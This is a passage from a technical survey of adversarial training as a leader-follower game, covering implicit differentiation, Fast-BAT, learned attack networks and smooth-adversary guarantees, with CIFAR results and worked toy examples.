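Suppose the term $\tfrac12\delta^2$ in the example is a transformation cost that appears only in the attacker's objective. The attacker still maximizes $w\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2$ and takes the same steps, but the learner's loss is now $w\delta$. At the best attack, $\delta = w$, the learner's loss is $w^2$ and its derivative is $2w$. The direct and interaction terms each contribute $w$, so omitting the interaction term would remove half of the gradient, however long the attack runs.

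Spam filtering has this structure. In the 2011 game with senders who only want low scores, every score falls by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma$. The interaction term contributes half of the derivative of that drop. A learner who left it out would underestimate how strongly larger weights encourage senders to rewrite their messages.

The same problem arises in the one-feature example from the least-squares game. A learner that followed only the direct term would keep raising the weight, as it did when it retrained after every attack.

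Some image attacks, such as the one Robey and colleagues use in training, also optimize a different objective from the learner's, so the interaction term may be nonzero even if the attack is exact. Their method leaves this term out. Pixels at the limit contribute nothing to it, so leaving it out may matter little when the attack pushes most pixels to the limit.

### Calculating the response without unrolling

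A learner can find $d\delta/dw$ without retracing the attack if it knows that the attack has reached a minimum of the attacker's cost $A$. The slope $\partial A/\partial\delta$ must then remain zero as the weights change. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\delta}{dw} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial\delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial\delta\,\partial w}.$$

Implicit differentiation uses only the end point of the attack, so the learner doesn't have to store the steps, and the memory required doesn't grow with their number. But the learner has to solve a system of linear equations with one unknown for every number the attacker can change, such as 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Iterative solvers can do this using only Hessian-vector products.

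In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) let the leader follow the gradient this formula gives. They prove that in zero-sum games, every stable resting point of this process is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. If the follower takes gradient steps instead of responding exactly, the leader must learn much more slowly than the follower. They also prove that in games where the players' losses are not opposite, play converges to stable points of the process, and they bound the time needed to get near a stable Stackelberg equilibrium. These guarantees are local, so they hold only if training starts close enough to the solution.

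Their reported experiments cover two small economic games and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to distinguish it from real data. The leader's update stopped the two networks from cycling in response to each other. None of the experiments includes a classifier under attack.

Stopping the attack early affects implicit differentiation differently from unrolling. In the example where both players share the loss $w\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2$, the implicit formula gives $d\delta/dw = 1$ after any number of steps. After one step, the interaction term is $0.5w$ and the total is exactly $w$, which is correct only because the loss is quadratic. With a real network, an unfinished attack can be far from any point where the formula is valid. The formula also needs adjusting when the attack reaches a constraint, because the slope of the attacker's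 objective isn't zero there.

### A faster version for images

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes that adjustment for image classifiers. It starts from fast adversarial training, which replaces the many steps of PGD with one. That step, like those in the usual form of PGD, moves each pixel according to only the sign of its gradient. The sign is $+1$ or $-1$ and almost never changes when the weights change slightly, so differentiating through a signed step gives zero, and unrolling such an attack would add nothing to ordinary training.

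Their method, Fast-BAT, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. The attacker starts from a point $z$ and minimizes a linear approximation of its cost plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta-z\rVert^2$ on moving away from it. The solution is a single gradient step of size $1/\lambda$, cut back to the limits. Zhang and colleagues then derive

$$\frac{d\delta}{dw} = -\frac1\lambda\,P\,\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial\delta\,\partial w},$$

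where $P$ sets the entries for pixels at their limits to zero. They drop the second derivatives of the attacker's cost with respect to the image, because common networks are close to piecewise linear. Including them raised accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points and took about a third more time.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. Each network faced the same limit in training and testing.

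| Training method | Unaltered images, 8/255 | 50-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Unaltered images, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 82.4 | 45.5 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary training, 7-step PGD | 81.4 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 61.6 | 23.0 | 121.5 |

Fast-BAT is clearly more robust than the other one-step method, especially at the larger limit, where fast training often collapses. Training with seven ordinary attack steps and no interaction term gives even more robustness, but takes about six times as long. If the learner has enough computing time for a stronger attack, using one seems to help more than differentiating through a weak one.

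It's also unclear how much of Fast-BAT's improvement comes from the interaction term. By the chain rule, the direct and interaction terms should have equal weight, but Zhang and colleagues use a separate learning rate for the interaction term, which at a limit of 8/255 gives it about half a percent of the direct term's weight. Fast-BAT's attack also differs from the fast method's because it starts from a point $z$ found by an extra gradient step that doesn't take the sign of the gradient. Training with a two-step signed attack gave 41.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller limit, so a second step alone doesn't explain the gain, but the use of an unsigned step might.

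The paper's test of different weights for the interaction term doesn't settle this. Three of the four accuracies under attack are identical to those in its test of different attack step sizes, and Zhang and colleagues say they adjusted the weight whenever they changed the step size. A run with the same attack and no interaction term would be more informative.

The Fast-BAT paper argues that the limit on the attack prevents the interaction term from vanishing, even when the attacker's cost is exactly the negative of the learner's loss. But its equations imply that the term does vanish for an exact attack, because pixels at a limit stay there and the loss has zero gradient with respect to the others. The term remains in Fast-BAT because the attacker optimizes a linear approximation of the loss.

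Under assumptions about errors in the gradient estimates, Fast-BAT approaches a stationary point, or a small region around one, at a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ updates. This guarantee applies to the game with the approximate attacker. Zhang and colleagues also criticize SALT for differentiating through the step that cuts attacks back to the limit, because that step has corners where no derivative exists. The criticism is correct, but it matters little in practice if SALT's attacks rarely reach the limit.

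### Training a network to attack

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the attacker's steps with a second neural network. This network takes an image and the gradient of the classifier's loss, and outputs the whole change to the image at once. Its last layer keeps the change to each pixel within the limit. The two networks train together, the attacker to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it. A two-step version passes the altered image and its new gradient through the attacker again.

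An attack network has an advantage over PGD because it can apply what it learns from one image to the next. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 618 seconds with the one-step attacker and 805 with the two-step attacker, compared with 1,311 for PGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the resulting classifiers were 51.2 and 54.3 percent accurate, respectively. A PGD-trained network was 47.0 percent accurate, but that figure came from an earlier paper. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD network themselves, and accuracy was 23.8 percent with PGD training, 28.7 with the one-step attacker, and 31.0 with the two-step attacker. Training with either learned attacker slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

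The method does not guarantee that the attack network comes near the best response. In one version, the attacker saw only the image and not the gradient, and the classifier reached 94.5 percent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 0.01 percent under PGD. It had learned to resist only the attacker it was trained against. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) argues that convolutional attack networks make an already difficult min-max problem harder, and uses a recurrent network instead to make training more stable.

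### Guarantees for attackers with a fixed procedure

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, take the unfinished attack as the starting point of their theory. They assume that the attacker has a list of procedures $\mathcal A_1,\dots,\mathcal A_k$, runs them all, and uses the most damaging result. The learner minimizes

$$\max_{i}\; L\big(w,\mathcal A_i(w)\big),$$

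averaged over any random choices in the procedures, and differentiates through the one that wins.

They call a procedure smooth if small changes in the weights lead to small changes in its output and in the output's derivative. Against smooth procedures, the learner's training can't cycle, and it finds an approximately stationary point in a number of updates that grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so doubling the precision can take 16 times as many updates. Training can start anywhere, whereas the analysis by Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff requires it to start near a solution. The stationary point may still be a poor solution.

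The constants in the theorem can be very large. For $K$ steps of gradient ascent on a general loss, the bound on how fast the attack can change with the weights is $(1+\eta\beta)^K$, where $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the loss. If $\eta\beta = 0.5$, this is about 58 for 10 steps and 11 million for 40. If the loss is concave in the attack, the bound grows only linearly in $K$. In tests on MNIST digits with up to 100 attack steps, the learner's gradients didn't grow exponentially, so the bound seems very loose in practice.

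More seriously, the theory excludes attacks that clip changes to a limit, as PGD does. Suppose the loss is $w\delta$, the attacker may choose $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and it takes one gradient step from 0 with step size $\eta$. The result is $\delta = \min(1, \eta w)$ for positive $w$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ jumps from $\eta$ to 0 at $w = 1/\eta$, so the attack isn't smooth. The MNIST experiments therefore used gradient ascent with no limit, where only the number and size of the steps restrain the attacker.

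In those experiments, the total gradient produced more robust networks than the direct term. In a tiny generative adversarial network with one parameter per player, the leader missed the correct answer with either gradient when the follower took 100 steps, but it got much closer with the total gradient. When the follower took 1,000 steps, the leader reached the correct answer with both gradients. Fiez and colleagues explain that the two gradients are nearly the same once the follower has almost converged, as the envelope theorem predicts.

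### When the real attacker takes other steps

A learner who unrolls one attack step may face an attacker who takes hundreds. To show the consequences in the earlier example, we add $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ to the learner's loss in both versions, which gives the learner a reason to prefer $w=1$. We also assume that the real attacker always finds its best response. The table gives the learner's loss after training in four ways.

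| Attack and gradient used in training | Both players share the loss | Attacker alone pays for changes |
|---|---|---|
| One step, direct term only | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| One step, both terms | 0.255 | 0.375 |
| Exact attack, direct term only | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Exact attack, both terms | 0.250 | 0.333 |

When the players share the loss, a learner who unrolls a single step does almost as well as possible, and one who runs the attack to the end doesn't need the interaction term. But when the attacker has its own costs, the learner needs the term even if it computes the attack exactly. In this example, training without the term ends at the Nash equilibrium, where the weight is 1/2, while the best weight to commit to is 1/3. Unrolling one step also gives 1/2, because one step covers only half the distance of the full attack.

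Preparing for a stronger attacker than the real one also increases the learner's loss. If the attacker with its own costs actually stops after one step, the best weight is 1/2, which gives a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.278 for a weight of 1/3.

The attacks in these examples all move in the right direction and differ only in how far they get. With a neural network, a different starting point can lead to a different attack, as in Jin and colleagues' example. A learner who unrolls one of these attacks learns nothing about the other. Training against a list of procedures helps only if the real attack resembles one on the list. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) compared attacks from a trained network with gradient-based attacks and concluded that they belong to different classes.

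Tests on images with attacks not used in training are encouraging. Fiez and colleagues trained against 10 steps of gradient ascent and tested with 5 to 40 steps, with different step sizes, and with Adam. Networks trained with the total gradient remained more robust than those trained with the direct term. Jiang and colleagues' two-step classifier had an accuracy of 52.1 percent under 100-step PGD and 57.1 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The learned attacker used in training reduced its accuracy to 52.7 percent, so that attack was about as strong as 100-step PGD.

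All of these attacks change pixels gradually and use the network's gradients, but a spammer replaces whole words and may see only whether a message arrives. To unroll the spammer's steps, the learner would need a differentiable model of how the spammer edits a message, including when the spammer gives up.
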